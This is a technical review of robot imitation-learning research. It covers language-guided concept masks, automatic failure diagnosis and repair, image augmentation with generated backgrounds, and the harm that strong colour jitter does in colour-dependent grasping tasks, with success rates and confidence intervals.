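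A heart produces the same mask whether it is red, striped or tiger-coloured, so one demonstration with a red heart covers all 81 colours without augmented copies. Augmentation can leave some sensitivity to colour, but a mask removes it entirely. The set of relevant features can also change without retraining. The researchers trained a policy on scenes with a tomato or an apple, each with its own instruction, then put both in front of the robot and asked for "a fruit". The policies with masks handled the new request better than one that received the instruction and the full image.

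Each policy trained on 10 to 50 demonstrations and was tested on 20 scenes per task. Across 13 tasks, the policies with masks needed fewer demonstrations than ordinary behavioural cloning. They were also more robust when objects changed colour or a new object appeared. In a study with 18 people, checking GPT-4's list took much less time than writing one by hand.

Both GPT-4 and the researchers made mistakes with the lists. When asked for a vowel with several colours, GPT-4 included plain yellow in its suggestions. For a consonant with a warm colour, the researchers' reference list left out the letter T, which GPT-4 had included. Human judgement is therefore an imperfect standard even for simple categories.

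If the list wrongly omits an obstacle, masking hides that obstacle from the policy. Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues therefore also tried giving the policy the full image along with the mask, and this version was robust to the changed scenes too. Masking also requires a program to find the objects correctly every time the robot acts. In VIMA, the simulator supplied perfect outlines. On Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, a segmentation model and a captioning model had to find and name the objects. The robot learned to throw away a drink from one demonstration with a soda can, then did the same with a water bottle. Most of the robot's failures came from wrong captions. The researchers reported that it succeeded consistently but didn't give the number of attempts.

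In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), the teacher sticks small printed markers on the objects that matter and names those objects aloud while demonstrating. Software blacks out everything else in the recorded images, and one network learns the task from what remains. A second network then learns to produce the same internal features from the full images. After training, the robot can work without markers, masks or a separate step to find the objects.

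Experiments on a real arm show why this is useful. A competing method that had to outline the relevant objects during use succeeded in fewer than 15% of attempts on every task. Dai and colleagues blamed this partly on the software losing track of objects once the gripper touched them. They also gave that method the full image, so it could still learn from irrelevant objects.

Ten people then taught the robot to put a cup under a coffee machine, with five minutes for each way of teaching. In that time they gave about 11 ordinary demonstrations on average, or about nine with markers and spoken explanations. The researchers pooled the recordings and trained each policy on seven minutes' worth. The robot succeeded more than 77% of the time with the explanations and about 40% without. Each figure comes from nine test scenes and three training runs. If that means 21 and 11 successes in 27 attempts,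 the 95% Wilson intervals are 59% to 89% and 25% to 59%, which barely overlap. Eight of the ten teachers had worked with robots before, and an ordinary owner may be less sure where to put the markers.

Dai and colleagues have teachers say what matters before training, whereas the owner in the 2023 method judges only one concept after a failure. Explaining in advance can prevent the first failure, but the teacher has to anticipate every relevant object, and people in the 2023 pilot found this difficult to do for concepts.

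### Preferences that nobody mentions

An instruction such as "throw away the can" leaves out much of what the user cares about. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu et al., 2024) describes a user who carries a can straight across a shirt on the floor but walks around a drill. A mask built from the instruction alone leaves out both the shirt and the drill. The two scenes then look the same to the policy, so it cannot fit both demonstrated paths.

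To find such conflicts, a program looks for pairs of demonstrations with the same mask but clearly different movements. It gives GPT-4 descriptions of both scenes and a note that the behaviour changed for a reason not given in the instruction. GPT-4 proposes hidden preferences, such as avoiding electronics, and gives each a probability. In a second query, GPT-4 picks the features that matter given the most likely preference, and the new mask includes the drill.

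The robot asks the user when no proposed preference stands out. The program measures this uncertainty by entropy, $H=-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability of the $k$-th preference, and the robot asks when $H$ is 1.0 or more. With natural logarithms, four equally likely preferences have an entropy of 1.39, so the robot asks. If one has a probability of 90% and three others share the rest equally, the entropy is about 0.4, and the robot goes ahead without asking. The probabilities are GPT-4's estimates, so if it assigned nearly all the probability to the wrong preference, the robot would act on that preference without asking.

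In nine simulated scenarios where GPT-4 had to guess the preference, the resulting policies tended to do better than those that relied on the instruction alone, but the advantage was statistically significant in only four. Each policy was tested on five scenes, so one extra success raised its score by 20 percentage points.

A study with 12 people covered preferences that a language model could not guess, such as someone's favourite food. Participants found it less effortful and less frustrating to state the preference in a sentence than to correct a list of features. Policies built on their statements also did better than policies built without asking them. The researchers scored these policies against the lists that the same people had corrected, assuming those lists were right. The failures in the 2023 pilot give some reason to doubt that assumption, although participants in this study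 started from a language model's suggestions.

A Spot robot learned its policy from demonstrations that avoided a drill. It then walked around a laptop, which had not appeared in training, but still walked across a pair of trousers. Adding recoloured or reshaped drills to the training data might not have taught it this distinction, which came from the language model's knowledge that drills and laptops are both electronic.

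### Repairing robots after failures in use

Work from 2026 has made both the diagnosis and the repair more automatic. The lightest repair requires no further training. *GuidedAttention* (Murooka, Nakajo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a policy that predicts a few points in the camera image, such as the corners of a towel, and then uses them to choose its movements. For training, a person clicks on the points in the first image of each demonstration, and tracking software follows them through the rest. In use, if a person sees that the robot has picked the wrong points, they can click on the right ones once, before it starts moving.

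The researchers tested the policy in simulation on three tasks, with 90 attempts per setting, and covered the table with coloured squares to change its appearance. Without help, the main version of the policy succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 54% for an ordinary policy without such points. With one correction at the start of each attempt, it succeeded 77% of the time. The correction lasts for one attempt, so a user would have to repeat it in every attempt that needed it. But a wrong click spoils only one attempt, whereas a wrong answer in the 2023 method changes the policy itself.

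Other researchers look for the cause of a failure inside the policy. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a monitor calculates a failure score from the policy's internal activity. The score is a weighted sum, so its difference from the usual value splits exactly into one contribution per feature:

$$s_t-\bar s=\sum_j w_j\,(z_{t,j}-\bar z_j).$$

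Here $z_{t,j}$ is the value of feature $j$ at step $t$, $\bar z_j$ is its usual value in successful attempts, and $w_j$ is its weight. Summing over the features that belong to a named concept gives that concept's share of the alarm. In one example, the policy decided to close the gripper before detecting that the bowl was within reach. This diagnosis needs no simulator and no search through edited scenes. But it explains only why the alarm went off, and a concept can contribute to the alarm without causing the failure. The 2023 search provides stronger evidence of cause because it changes the concept and reruns the policy.

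*F4R* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the diagnosis of a failure to generate new training data. The researchers gave videos of failed attempts to GPT-5.5, which identified the stage that went wrong and the scene features responsible. Software then rebuilt the scene in a simulator and varied only those features around their values in the failed attempt. A planning program adapted movements from earlier successful demonstrations to each variant, and the researchers kept the runs that worked. They trained the policy, a version of π0.5, on these runs and the original recordings, then trained it further in the simulator with reinforcement learning.

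They compared this with spending an hour collecting new demonstrations of the failed situations, and with varying the simulated scenes broadly instead of around the diagnosed cause. All three methods had the same preparation time. Each figure below is an average over four tasks on a real arm, with 20 attempts per task.

| Training | Success in familiar conditions | Success in conditions that had caused failures |
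|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 62.5% | 26.25% |
| One hour of new demonstrations | 91.25% | 71.25% |
| Broad variation in simulation | 87.5% | 77.5% |
| Variation around the diagnosed cause (F4R) | 93.75% | 90% |

With 80 attempts each, the Wilson interval for F4R in the difficult conditions is 81% to 95%, just above the 61% to 80% for new demonstrations. It overlaps with the 67% to 85% for broad variation, so the benefit of the diagnosis is less certain than that of the simulator. The hour also excludes computing time for training, which is considerable for reinforcement learning.

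Yu and colleagues had people label 80 attempts by hand to check the diagnosis. GPT-5.5 agreed with them on both the stage and the cause in 69 cases, and in 74 with a second try. Outside an experiment, nobody would know which cases needed the second try. Four of the six remaining errors involved a slightly shifted camera and two a change in lighting. Image augmentation could often deal with such changes, so an automatic diagnosis may overlook some of the failures that are easiest to fix.

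The simulator computes a new movement for each variant, so the owner no longer has to say whether a concept affects the reach. But F4R keeps the original definition of success for each task, so if a robot brings a glass vessel that its owner considers a cup, the program counts the task as completed and has no failure to repair.

*RoboCoEvo* (Qi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also starts from failures, but uses an AI agent, GPT-6 Astra, to group similar ones and write one recovery program for each group. The researchers accept a program only if it succeeds in at least 70% of the failed situations they held back for testing. They then create similar situations by slightly moving the robot or the objects, run the program from each, and use the successful recoveries as training data. Unlike edited copies, this data includes examples of recovering from failure.

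All the tests took place in simulation. After two rounds, the average success rate rose from 79% to 93% on the 50 tasks of RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots, and from 79% to 91% on ten kitchen tasks. On one long task, picking up rubbish, the researchers compared targeted recoveries with a similar amount of ordinary successful demonstrations. The original policy succeeded in 42.5% of 40 attempts, compared with 35% after adding the ordinary demonstrations and 58% after adding the recoveries. Writing a separate program for each failure lowered the rate to 20%. The researchers attribute this to the independent programs solving similar problems with different movements.

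The repair also changed which failures remained. When Qi and colleagues applied the first-round programs to the improved policy, the programs recognised only 54% to 72% of its failures, compared with at least 94% before. After the agent revised the programs, they recognised at least 93%.

According to the overview in *FailPatch* (2026), methods that learn from failures during deployment typically rely on reinforcement learning, reward estimates, expert interventions, or failed attempts as examples of what to avoid. Most do not ask the user which differences matter. An expert who takes over the controls reveals a preference only for that situation. The policy still has to work out whether the expert steered away from a glass vessel because of its material, its position or its owner.

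## Editing the images of recorded demonstrations

The methods in the previous section learn from a failure or from a person which features matter. Most engineers who augment images instead decide in advance that the room, the tabletop, the lighting and any objects not involved in the task are irrelevant. They change these in the recorded images and keep the recorded actions. The edits range from shifting an image by a few pixels to replacing the whole room with a generated one. Stronger edits prepare a policy for larger changes but destroy more of the image, so the engineer needs to know which pixels the action depends on.

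### From crops to overlays

A random crop cuts a slightly smaller window out of the image at a random position and enlarges it to the original size. With a 90% window on an image of 84 by 84 pixels, the contents can shift by about eight pixels. The recorded reach is still correct when the mug appears in a new place, because the gripper and the table shift with it and the image still shows how far the gripper has to travel. Training on crops discourages the policy from tying an action to exact pixel positions.

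Colour jitter randomly changes the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of the whole image, which roughly imitates a different lamp or camera. Large hue changes can erase colours that the task depends on. Crops and jitter take almost no computing time, and researchers often combine them with stronger edits.

A blunter edit uses a mask to preserve the robot and the objects it handles, and corrupts the rest of the image. *Augmentron* (Tandon, Doriwala and colleagues, 2026) applies one of five corruptions to each demonstration: random static, coarse pixelation, heavy blur, complete blackout or colour jitter. The edited images don't look like any real room, but the arm, cup and saucer are unchanged.

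Random overlay needs no mask. It blends each training image with an unrelated photograph, for example half and half, so the mug and the wall behind it fade equally. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation*, vary the strength of the blend from pixel to pixel. They posted the paper in August 2026 but had presented the work at a workshop in 2024, and it uses the smaller policies of that time. The edited image is

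$$x^* = s\odot x + (1-s)\odot x_0,\qquad s=\min(g,\,0.8).$$

Here $x$ is the recorded image, $x_0$ is a random photograph or pattern, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The saliency $g$, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how much changing a pixel would change the output of the policy's image-processing network. A pixel on the wall with $g=0.1$ keeps 10% of its original value. A pixel on the mug with $g=1$ keeps 80% because of the cap at 0.8, so even the most important pixels vary a little. The overlays start only after ten passes through the data, when the network has begun to learn the task, and are applied to half of each training batch.

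Zhuang and colleagues tested these edits on four tasks from the simulated benchmark robomimic, including putting a can in a bin and fitting a nut over a peg. They trained three kinds of policy on each task and made 150 attempts with each combination. The table gives averages over all twelve combinations.

| Training images | Familiar conditions | New lighting | New lighting with shadows | New background | Added objects |
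|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 84% | 45% | 28% | 12% | 36% |
| Crops and colour jitter | 83% | 75% | 52% | 20% | 38% |
| Crops and random overlay | 82% | 82% | 76% | 58% | 62% |
| Crops and saliency-guided overlay | 85% | 84% | 80% | 65% | 74% |

Colour jitter works for plain lighting changes but much less well once shadows appear, and it hardly helps against new backgrounds or added objects. Random overlay does far better against those two changes, although its images look like double exposures. Saliency adds another 7 points on new backgrounds and 12 with added objects. When a real arm put a toy in a cup, these two kinds of change lowered the success rate from its level in familiar conditions by 71 points with crops alone, 18 with random overlay and 5 with saliency. That test covered a single easy task, with 20 attempts per policy and condition.

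A further experiment tested one kind of policy on three of the simulated tasks. Completely replacing the less salient regions and leaving the salient ones untouched left a shortfall of 6 points with added objects but 55 points with new backgrounds. The salient regions probably include some of the surrounding table, which then looks the same in every training image. The full method, which alters the salient regions slightly, cut the shortfall with new backgrounds to 13 points.

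A saliency map shows what the policy currently uses, which may not be what it should use. If a policy has learned to find the bin by a scratch on the table, saliency-guided editing would preserve the scratch. Zhuang and colleagues noticed that the maps often disagreed with human judgement. For example, while the robot fitted the nut over the peg, the front camera's map highlighted neither. The simplest policy's maps matched human intuition best, but with either kind of overlay that policy succeeded in only 5% of attempts at a two-armed task with new backgrounds.

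### Replacing backgrounds, 2022 to 2025

By 2022, image generators could fill a chosen area of a picture to match a written description, which is called inpainting. *CACTI* (2022) used inpainting to add objects unrelated to the task to robot recordings, with masks and labels that people supplied. These edits change only small parts of the image, which seems to limit their effect. *RoboEngine* (Yuan, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of inpainting on a real arm in unfamiliar rooms, and the robot completed 11 of 48 attempts, compared with 5 of 48 without it.

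*GenAug* (Chen, Kiami and colleagues, 2023) also changed the handled objects and the background. Starting from 10 demonstrations in one simple setting, it reported 40% better generalisation to new scenes and objects. Several safeguards helped keep the recorded actions correct. When the generator replaced a basket with a bucket, it worked from a three-dimensional model placed at the centre of the original, which gave the bucket a plausible shape and position. The robot picked things up from above with a suction cup, so the new shape seldom changed the right point of contact, whereas it often would with a two-fingered gripper. The program also discarded any added object that overlapped the target or its destination. It did not check the route between them, but this matters less for an arm that reaches down from above.

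*Scaling Robot Learning with Semantically Imagined Experience* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) introduced ROSIE, a system that automated the choice of edits. A language model proposed a new object, a second model found the region to change, and an image generator repainted that region in every frame. ROSIE could also rewrite the instruction, turning a recording of "pick green rice chip bag" into one of "pick blue microfiber cloth" with the same movements. The researchers used the edited recordings to further train RT-1, an earlier policy built on 130,000 demonstrations that 13 robots had collected over 17 months. The new policy did at least 75% better than RT-1 at placing objects into containers it had not seen. After training on images in which the generator had painted a sink over the counter, the policy could put objects into a real metal sink.

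All these systems depended on finding the robot and the objects accurately. Teoh, Patidar and colleagues (2024), in *Green Screen Augmentation Enables Scene Generalisation in Robotic Manipulation*, avoided most of this problem by recording 50 demonstrations of each of eight tasks in front of green cloth and replacing everything green with random textures. They tested the policies in three unfamiliar rooms, with about 112 attempts per task. The average success rate was 91%, compared with 55% for unedited images, 70% for shifts and colour changes, and 75% for inpainting with automatically found masks.

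GreenAug requires engineers to cover the scene before they record, so it doesn't work on old recordings. It can also harm a policy when the edits change the objects themselves. In one test, the researchers trained a policy on a green cup and replaced the cup's surface with random textures. Success with a soft toy rose from 0% to 84%, but success with cups fell from 95% to 83%. They suspected that the strong textures had obscured the cup's shape. Blacking out the background during use raised average success only to 58%, because the network that drew the masks often failed in new rooms.

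Yuan and colleagues removed the need for a green screen. Standard segmentation tools outlined robots poorly, so the team labelled 3,800 images from more than 35 datasets, including the robots' cables, and trained a segmentation model on them. A generator then drew a new scene around the outlined robot and objects. The demonstrations came from a single room, and in six new scenes the robot completed 29 of 48 attempts at folding a towel or putting a computer mouse on its pad. All the tables were 73 to 76 centimetres high, so the recorded reaching motions still suited them.

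### Augmentron step by step

RoboEngine generates a separate background for each frame, so the wall may change between frames and two cameras may show different rooms. Augmentron, by Tandon and colleagues, instead generates a scene once and renders it from each camera's viewpoint. It processes recordings from two fixed cameras and two on the robot's wrists.

The program first identifies the pixels to protect. The recording includes the angle of every joint, so the program can pose a three-dimensional model of the robot to match and project its outline into each camera's view. To find the objects, a language model turns the task description into search terms, such as "cup" and "saucer", and a segmentation model outlines whatever matches. The program widens each object's outline by six pixels so that the edit doesn't alter the object's edges. It outlines the tabletop separately, because some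 edits replace it and others keep it.

The next step recovers the empty scene. The program takes up to 96 frames from a demonstration, discards the protected pixels, and computes the median of the remaining pixels at each position. The arm covers any patch of table for only part of the recording, so the median usually shows the table. An image generator then edits this picture into a new setting. It also produces square images for the four walls, the floor and the ceiling of a new room.

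For a fixed camera, the program uses one background image for the whole demonstration. For a wrist camera, it calculates the camera's position at each step from the joint angles and renders the new room or tabletop from there. In both cases, it then pastes the original pixels of the robot and objects on top. The actions and the instruction do not change.

Generating one scene per recording is also much faster. On eight high-end graphics processors, Augmentron edited 30 minutes of recordings from four cameras in 28 minutes, while RoboEngine took more than eight hours.

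Pasting the original pixels preserves an object's exact shape and position, but also the lighting of the original room. This would be a problem for the glass mug, because its pixels would still show the old table through the glass, and a policy could learn to treat that piece of table as part of the mug. The experiments used a cup and saucer, a towel, and a flower that the robot had to put in a vase.

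### Replacing half of the real images

Adding edited copies usually enlarges the dataset, which makes it hard to tell whether variety or quantity helped. Tandon and colleagues therefore compared two policies trained on the same 1,793 real demonstrations, a little over nine hours in total. One policy trained on the original recordings. For the other, they replaced the images in half of the demonstrations with edited versions, showing new rooms in a quarter of the total and new tabletops in another quarter. Both policies started from π0.5 and trained for 30,000 steps.

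The researchers then made 50 attempts per task in each of three conditions: the familiar setting, the same setting with irrelevant objects added, and a reflective steel surface in place of the wooden one. Each cell shows the success rate with real images only, then with half of the images edited. Both towel figures for the familiar setting and the real-only towel figures for the other two conditions were calculated from the published totals.

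| Condition | Cup on saucer | Folding a towel | Flower in vase | All 150 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar setting | 86% → 72% | 68% → 88% | 46% → 70% | 66.7% → 76.7% |
| Added objects | 16% → 52% | 26% → 52% | 12% → 32% | 18.0% → 45.3% |
| Steel surface | 78% → 80% | 54% → 94% | 20% → 28% | 50.7% → 67.3% |

The gain is clearest with added objects, where every task improved and the 95% Wilson intervals for the totals, 13% to 25% and 38% to 53%, are far apart. On the steel surface, the intervals for the totals nearly touch, and most of the gain comes from the towel. In the familiar setting, the intervals overlap.

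The paper states that editing half of the data improved every task in every condition, but in the familiar setting the cup task fell from 43 successes in 50 attempts to 36. The intervals overlap (74% to 93% and 58% to 83%), so the fall may be due to chance. It may also be a real effect, since the edited dataset held only half as many real images of the scene in which the robot was tested. The towel and flower tasks improved in that same scene, which is evidence against a general harm from editing.

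These intervals account only for chance in the attempts. Training also involves chance, such as in the order of the examples, and the researchers trained only one model per recipe. A second run of the same recipe could produce a policy that scores several points higher or lower, and nobody has measured this variation. It is probably too small to explain the difference with added objects, but the cup result and the familiar total could easily change.

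### Random noise against generated rooms

In a second experiment, Tandon and colleagues compared three ways of enlarging the full set of real demonstrations. The first used Augmentron to add one copy with new rooms and another with new tabletops. The second added one copy with backgrounds generated by RoboEngine, and the third added one copy with noise outside the mask. All three policies trained for 45,000 steps, and each figure comes from 150 attempts.

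| Condition | Augmentron | RoboEngine | Noise outside the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar setting | 71.3% | 57.3% | 68.7% |
| Added objects | 66.0% | 53.3% | 52.0% |
| Steel surface | 60.7% | 41.3% | 48.0% |

The noise backgrounds require no image generator, and they did about as well as RoboEngine under both kinds of change and better in the familiar setting. RoboEngine may have been at a disadvantage because it was designed and tested with one camera, while these policies used three, two of them on moving wrists. Even so, a realistic background isn't automatically more useful than noise.

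Augmentron leads in all three conditions, but its lead over noise comes mostly from one task. With the flower and vase, the policy trained on Augmentron's images succeeded 60%, 44% and 28% of the time in the three conditions, and the one trained on noise succeeded 26%, 6% and 6% of the time. On the other two tasks together, Augmentron averaged 77% in every condition, while noise averaged 90% in the familiar setting, 75% with added objects and 69% on steel. Augmentron may do better with the flower because putting a stem into a narrow opening depends on judging distance from the wrist-camera images, which is easier when the table is stable and correctly rendered. The experiment cannot confirm this, because Augmentron's policy also trained on three times the original volume of data, while the other two policies trained on twice the original volume.

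The comparison lacks a policy trained on real images alone for 45,000 steps. Relative to the shorter run, noise raised the success rate with added objects from 18.0% to 52.0% but left the rate on steel about the same (50.7% without noise, 48.0% with it). Static and blur may teach a policy to ignore clutter without preparing it for a shiny surface under the objects.

### Teaching the network which regions matter

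Editing backgrounds indirectly trains the policy to attend to the task, since the background no longer predicts the action. *RoboAug* also does this directly. For each task, a person spends about a minute drawing boxes around the task-relevant regions of a single image, about five on average. Software finds the matching regions in the first frame of each remaining demonstration and tracks them through the later frames. It then pastes them onto generated tabletops of wood, stone and similar materials.

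During training, the policy's image network also processes pictures in which everything but one region is black. An additional loss pulls together the network's descriptions of the same region in different images and pushes apart those of different regions. For the picture $i$ it is

$$-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot u_p/\tau)}{\sum_{j\ne i}\exp(u_i\cdot u_j/\tau)}.$$

Here $u_i$ is the network's description of picture $i$, a vector scaled to unit length, and $u_i\cdot u_j$ measures how similar two descriptions are. $P(i)$ contains the other pictures of the same region, and $\tau$ is 0.07. For example, compare a picture of corn with another picture of corn and a picture of a pot. If the similarity is 0.9 to the corn and 0.5 to the pot, the loss is about 0.003. If both similarities are 0.9, the network does not distinguish corn from pot, and the loss is 0.69.

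The researchers tested *RoboAug* on three robots, with five tasks per robot and 50 demonstrations per task, and changed the background, lighting and surrounding objects together. The average success rate across the 15 tasks was about 15% without augmentation, 36% with a version of GenAug and 58% with *RoboAug*. Training included no lighting changes or added objects, so part of the benefit of varying backgrounds carried over to other kinds of change.

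In 40 attempts per variant across two of the tasks, the robot succeeded 6 times with neither the region loss nor the new backgrounds, 13 times with the region loss alone, 22 times with the new backgrounds alone and 27 times with both. The region loss also depends on an extra network layer that uses the full image to weight its parts. Without this layer, the complete method succeeded only 6 times, compared with 22 for the new backgrounds alone.

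Better masks also helped. With backgrounds and region loss in place, masks from an automatic detector gave 22 successes, masks that started from the one annotated image gave 27, and masks annotated by hand in every frame gave 30. Poor masks create invalid copies. If the software misses the corn, the generator paints over it, and the recorded action teaches the robot to grasp at an empty table.

### The ratio of real to edited data

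The best ratio of edited to real images is unclear. Yu, Xiao and colleagues used equal numbers of each when they trained RT-1 further. Yuan and colleagues made between one and six edited copies of each of 50 towel-folding demonstrations and scored the resulting policies from 0 to 6 in three new scenes. The average score was 1.6 without edited backgrounds, 3.6 with one copy, 4.2 with two or four, and 4.4 with six. With 24 attempts per score, the differences beyond two copies mean little. Replacing half of a doubled dataset with the original images made no clear difference. But the researchers scored these policies only in new scenes, where the original background is of no use.

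The theory of averaging over edits predicts that success will plateau as the ratio of edited to real images rises, but in the *RoboAug* experiments it eventually fell. On a bowl-stacking task, success peaked at about five edited images per real one and fell rapidly beyond fifteen. The researchers attribute the fall to the network's limited capacity. A small flaw shared by all the edited images, such as a hard edge around each pasted object, would have a similar effect, because at fifteen to one the policy trains almost entirely on flawed images.

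In the Augmentron experiments, Tandon and colleagues also trained a policy on all the real demonstrations plus two edited copies of each, which raised the edited share of images from half to two thirds. After 30,000 steps, this policy succeeded more often with added objects (50.7% against 45.3%) but less often in the familiar setting (68.0% against 76.7%) and on steel (58.7% against 67.3%). Its dataset was three times as large, so it had seen each image a third as often. When training continued to 45,000 steps, its success rate rose to 66.0% with added objects and by two or three points in the other two settings. Some of the apparent harm from a larger share of edited data was therefore due to unfinished training.

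### Realism or variety

In the green-screen experiments, random textures led to 91% success and generated rooms to 77% with the same green cloth and masks, even though generated rooms look more like the places where the robot will work. Teoh and colleagues then compared three sets of 5,771 images on two of the tasks. Success was 48% without edits, 65% with plain colours, 66% with computer-generated noise patterns and 87% with varied textures. The textures looked no more like real rooms than the noise did, but they differed from each other much more. Textures were also about a hundred times faster to apply than generated rooms.

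Yuan and colleagues found a small advantage for realistic backgrounds, but only when the scene fitted the positions of the robot and the objects. The robot completed 24 of 48 attempts after training with random textures, 23 with ordinary photographs, 23 with generated scenes that ignored those positions, and 29 with scenes generated to fit them. The Wilson intervals for 24 and 29 successes are 36% to 64% and 46% to 73%, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the fitted scenes were better than textures. In the larger tests for *RoboAug*, which used the same two kinds of background from RoboEngine, the success rate over 15 tasks was about 32% with generated scenes and 25% with textures.

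The number of cameras may explain why the studies disagree. Both experiments that favoured generated scenes used a single fixed camera. Teoh and colleagues used three, two on the wrist, and found that the generators made poor images for the wrist views, sometimes painting over the gripper as if it were background. Augmentron's rooms, which stay consistent across cameras and over time, did better than both RoboEngine's scenes and noise. A believable background is probably worth generating only when it is also geometrically right. Otherwise, simpler variation does as well or better.

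In *CRAFT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a much larger benefit from realism. They moved the robot's arms in a simulator, kept only the outlines of the scene, and used a video generator to turn these into realistic recordings. Under unfamiliar coloured lights, their policies succeeded in 43 of 60 attempts at three two-armed tasks, compared with 30 after colour jitter and 4 with no augmentation. On new backgrounds, they succeeded in 43 of 60, compared with 15 after RoboEngine's edits. However, these policies trained on 1,000 generated demonstrations with objects in many new positions, while the others had at most a few hundred with the original movements. The extra movements alone didn't account for the gain, since policies trained on a smaller set with only new positions succeeded in 10 and 12 of 60 attempts. Realism, quantity and new positions all changed at once, so the experiment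 can't show how much each contributed. Even with fewer demonstrations and no new movements, colour jitter achieved about two thirds of the improvement in the lighting test, with almost no extra computation.

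## Varying colour when the task depends on colour

Colour jitter is so easy to apply that engineers often use it without checking whether the task depends on colour. The changes are usually small. *MemoryVLA* (2025), for example, shifts hue by at most 0.05 of the colour circle, or 18 degrees. *RoboBERT* (2025) recommends jitter because it makes a policy rely less on colour, on the grounds that edges, shapes and textures carry more information about the task. Relying less on colour makes sense if a robot has to fetch the only mug on the table, but not if there are two mugs that differ only in colour and the user wants the red one.

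### A benchmark that doesn't need colour

In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (July 2026), Marino Watanabe, Takami Sato and Kentaro Yoshioka measured how much strong colour jitter harms a policy. They had built a program that searches for the spotlight settings most likely to make a robot fail, and they tried colour augmentation as a defence. They trained two versions of SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, on simulated tasks from LIBERO, the benchmark that LIBERO-Plus extends. One version learned from the original images and the other from images whose colours they had changed at random. They rotated the hue by up to 180 degrees in either direction, so that any colour could become any other. They also multiplied the saturation by a factor between 0 and 4 and the brightness by a factor between 0.2 and 3, and made smaller changes to contrast and sharpness.

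The augmentation seemed to work. On LIBERO-Object, a set of ten tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket, the plain and augmented versions both succeeded in about 90% of 500 attempts under ordinary light. Under a spotlight with random settings, the plain version's success rate fell to 7.8%, while the augmented version's was 91.6%.

The researchers then converted the camera images to grey while the policies were running. The plain version succeeded 10.0% of the time and the augmented one 90.5%. On two other sets of LIBERO tasks, the plain version never succeeded with grey images, and the augmented one stayed within three percentage points of its success rate with colour images.

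The results on grey images alone do not establish Watanabe and colleagues' conclusion that the augmented policy had learned to discard colour as noise. The augmented policy had trained on some nearly grey images, because a saturation factor near zero removes almost all colour. Its score shows that it can work without colour, but it might still use colour when it is available. The plain policy's collapse is also ambiguous, because that policy had never seen a grey image and might have failed on any unfamiliar picture.

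The test does show that a policy can score 90% on LIBERO-Object without colour, so the benchmark cannot reveal whether training has left a policy unable to distinguish colours. The benchmark's tasks rarely require a choice between objects of the same shape. Some policies may not even need to identify the object. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, asked SmolVLA for a different object in familiar LIBERO-Object scenes, and the arm went to where the scene's original task had taken it. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a policy reached for the salad dressing after the researchers had removed it, and made almost the same movement when the instruction was a string of random letters.

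### Choosing between two balls

Watanabe and colleagues tested a task that does need colour by putting a red ball and a blue ball of the same shape in front of a small real arm and telling it which one to pick up. They recorded 240 demonstrations, covering every placement of the two balls on four marked positions. They trained three versions each of SmolVLA and the larger π0.5, one on the original images, one with the strong colour changes from the simulation, and one with the same changes but with hue fixed, a recipe they call ChromaGuard.

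Each version made 80 attempts in ordinary light, 40 for each colour, and 80 more under a coloured spotlight chosen to cause failures. The counts below are calculated from the paper's success rates and the percentage of failures in which the arm grasped the wrong ball.

| Policy and training images | Success | Wrong ball | Other failure | Success under the spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, original | 63 | 2 | 15 | 17 |
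| SmolVLA, all colour properties varied | 39 | 37 | 4 | 30 |
| SmolVLA, hue fixed | 76 | 0 | 4 | 71 |
| π0.5, original | 38 | 35 | 7 | 15 |
| π0.5, all colour properties varied | 32 | 38 | 10 | 38 |
| π0.5, hue fixed | 41 | 39 | 0 | 44 |

In ordinary light, varying every property cut SmolVLA's success rate from 78.8% (95% Wilson interval 69% to 86%) to 48.8% (38% to 60%), and 90.2% of the failures involved the wrong ball. The arm picked the right ball 39 times and the wrong one 37 times, about what random choice would produce. The earlier two-ball calculation gives this result for a policy that judges each ball by its own hue, and there is no sign that SmolVLA learned to compare the balls instead.

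The same augmentation probably improved the arm's handling. Failures unrelated to colour fell from 15 to 4, so a researcher who counted only how often the arm picked up a ball would have seen an improvement.

It is less clear where the model lost the colour information. Watanabe and colleagues describe the visual network as degrading into a greyscale processor, but they also report that they froze SmolVLA's vision encoder, which turns images into numbers, and trained the part that produces the movements. If so, the encoder's output still distinguished red from blue as well as before, and the trained part had learned to ignore the difference. This would make the damage easier to repair, since further training on unaltered images could teach that part to use colour again without rebuilding the model's vision, though the researchers did not try this.

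### Keeping hue fixed

In ordinary light, SmolVLA with hue fixed succeeded 95.0% of the time (interval 88% to 98%) and never grasped the wrong ball. That interval lies above the plain version's. Under the spotlight, it succeeded 88.8% of the time, compared with 21.3% for the plain version and 37.5% for the version with varied hue.

Hue variation also gave no extra protection against the spotlight. In a task with a single red ball, where colour is irrelevant, SmolVLA's success rate under the spotlight was 0% in 40 attempts with plain training and 67.5% with augmentation, whether or not the augmentation varied hue.

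ChromaGuard is presented as adversarial training, which would mean finding the most damaging colour change for each image and training on that. This search takes too much computation for models of this size, so ChromaGuard draws the changes at random. In practice, it is strong colour jitter with the hue control switched off, and it adds no significant computing time.

The augmentation can still vary saturation, because this rarely removes colour altogether. If the saturation factor is drawn uniformly between 0 and 4, only about 6% of training images keep less than a quarter of their original saturation. In the rest, the red ball still looks red, though it may be duller or more vivid.

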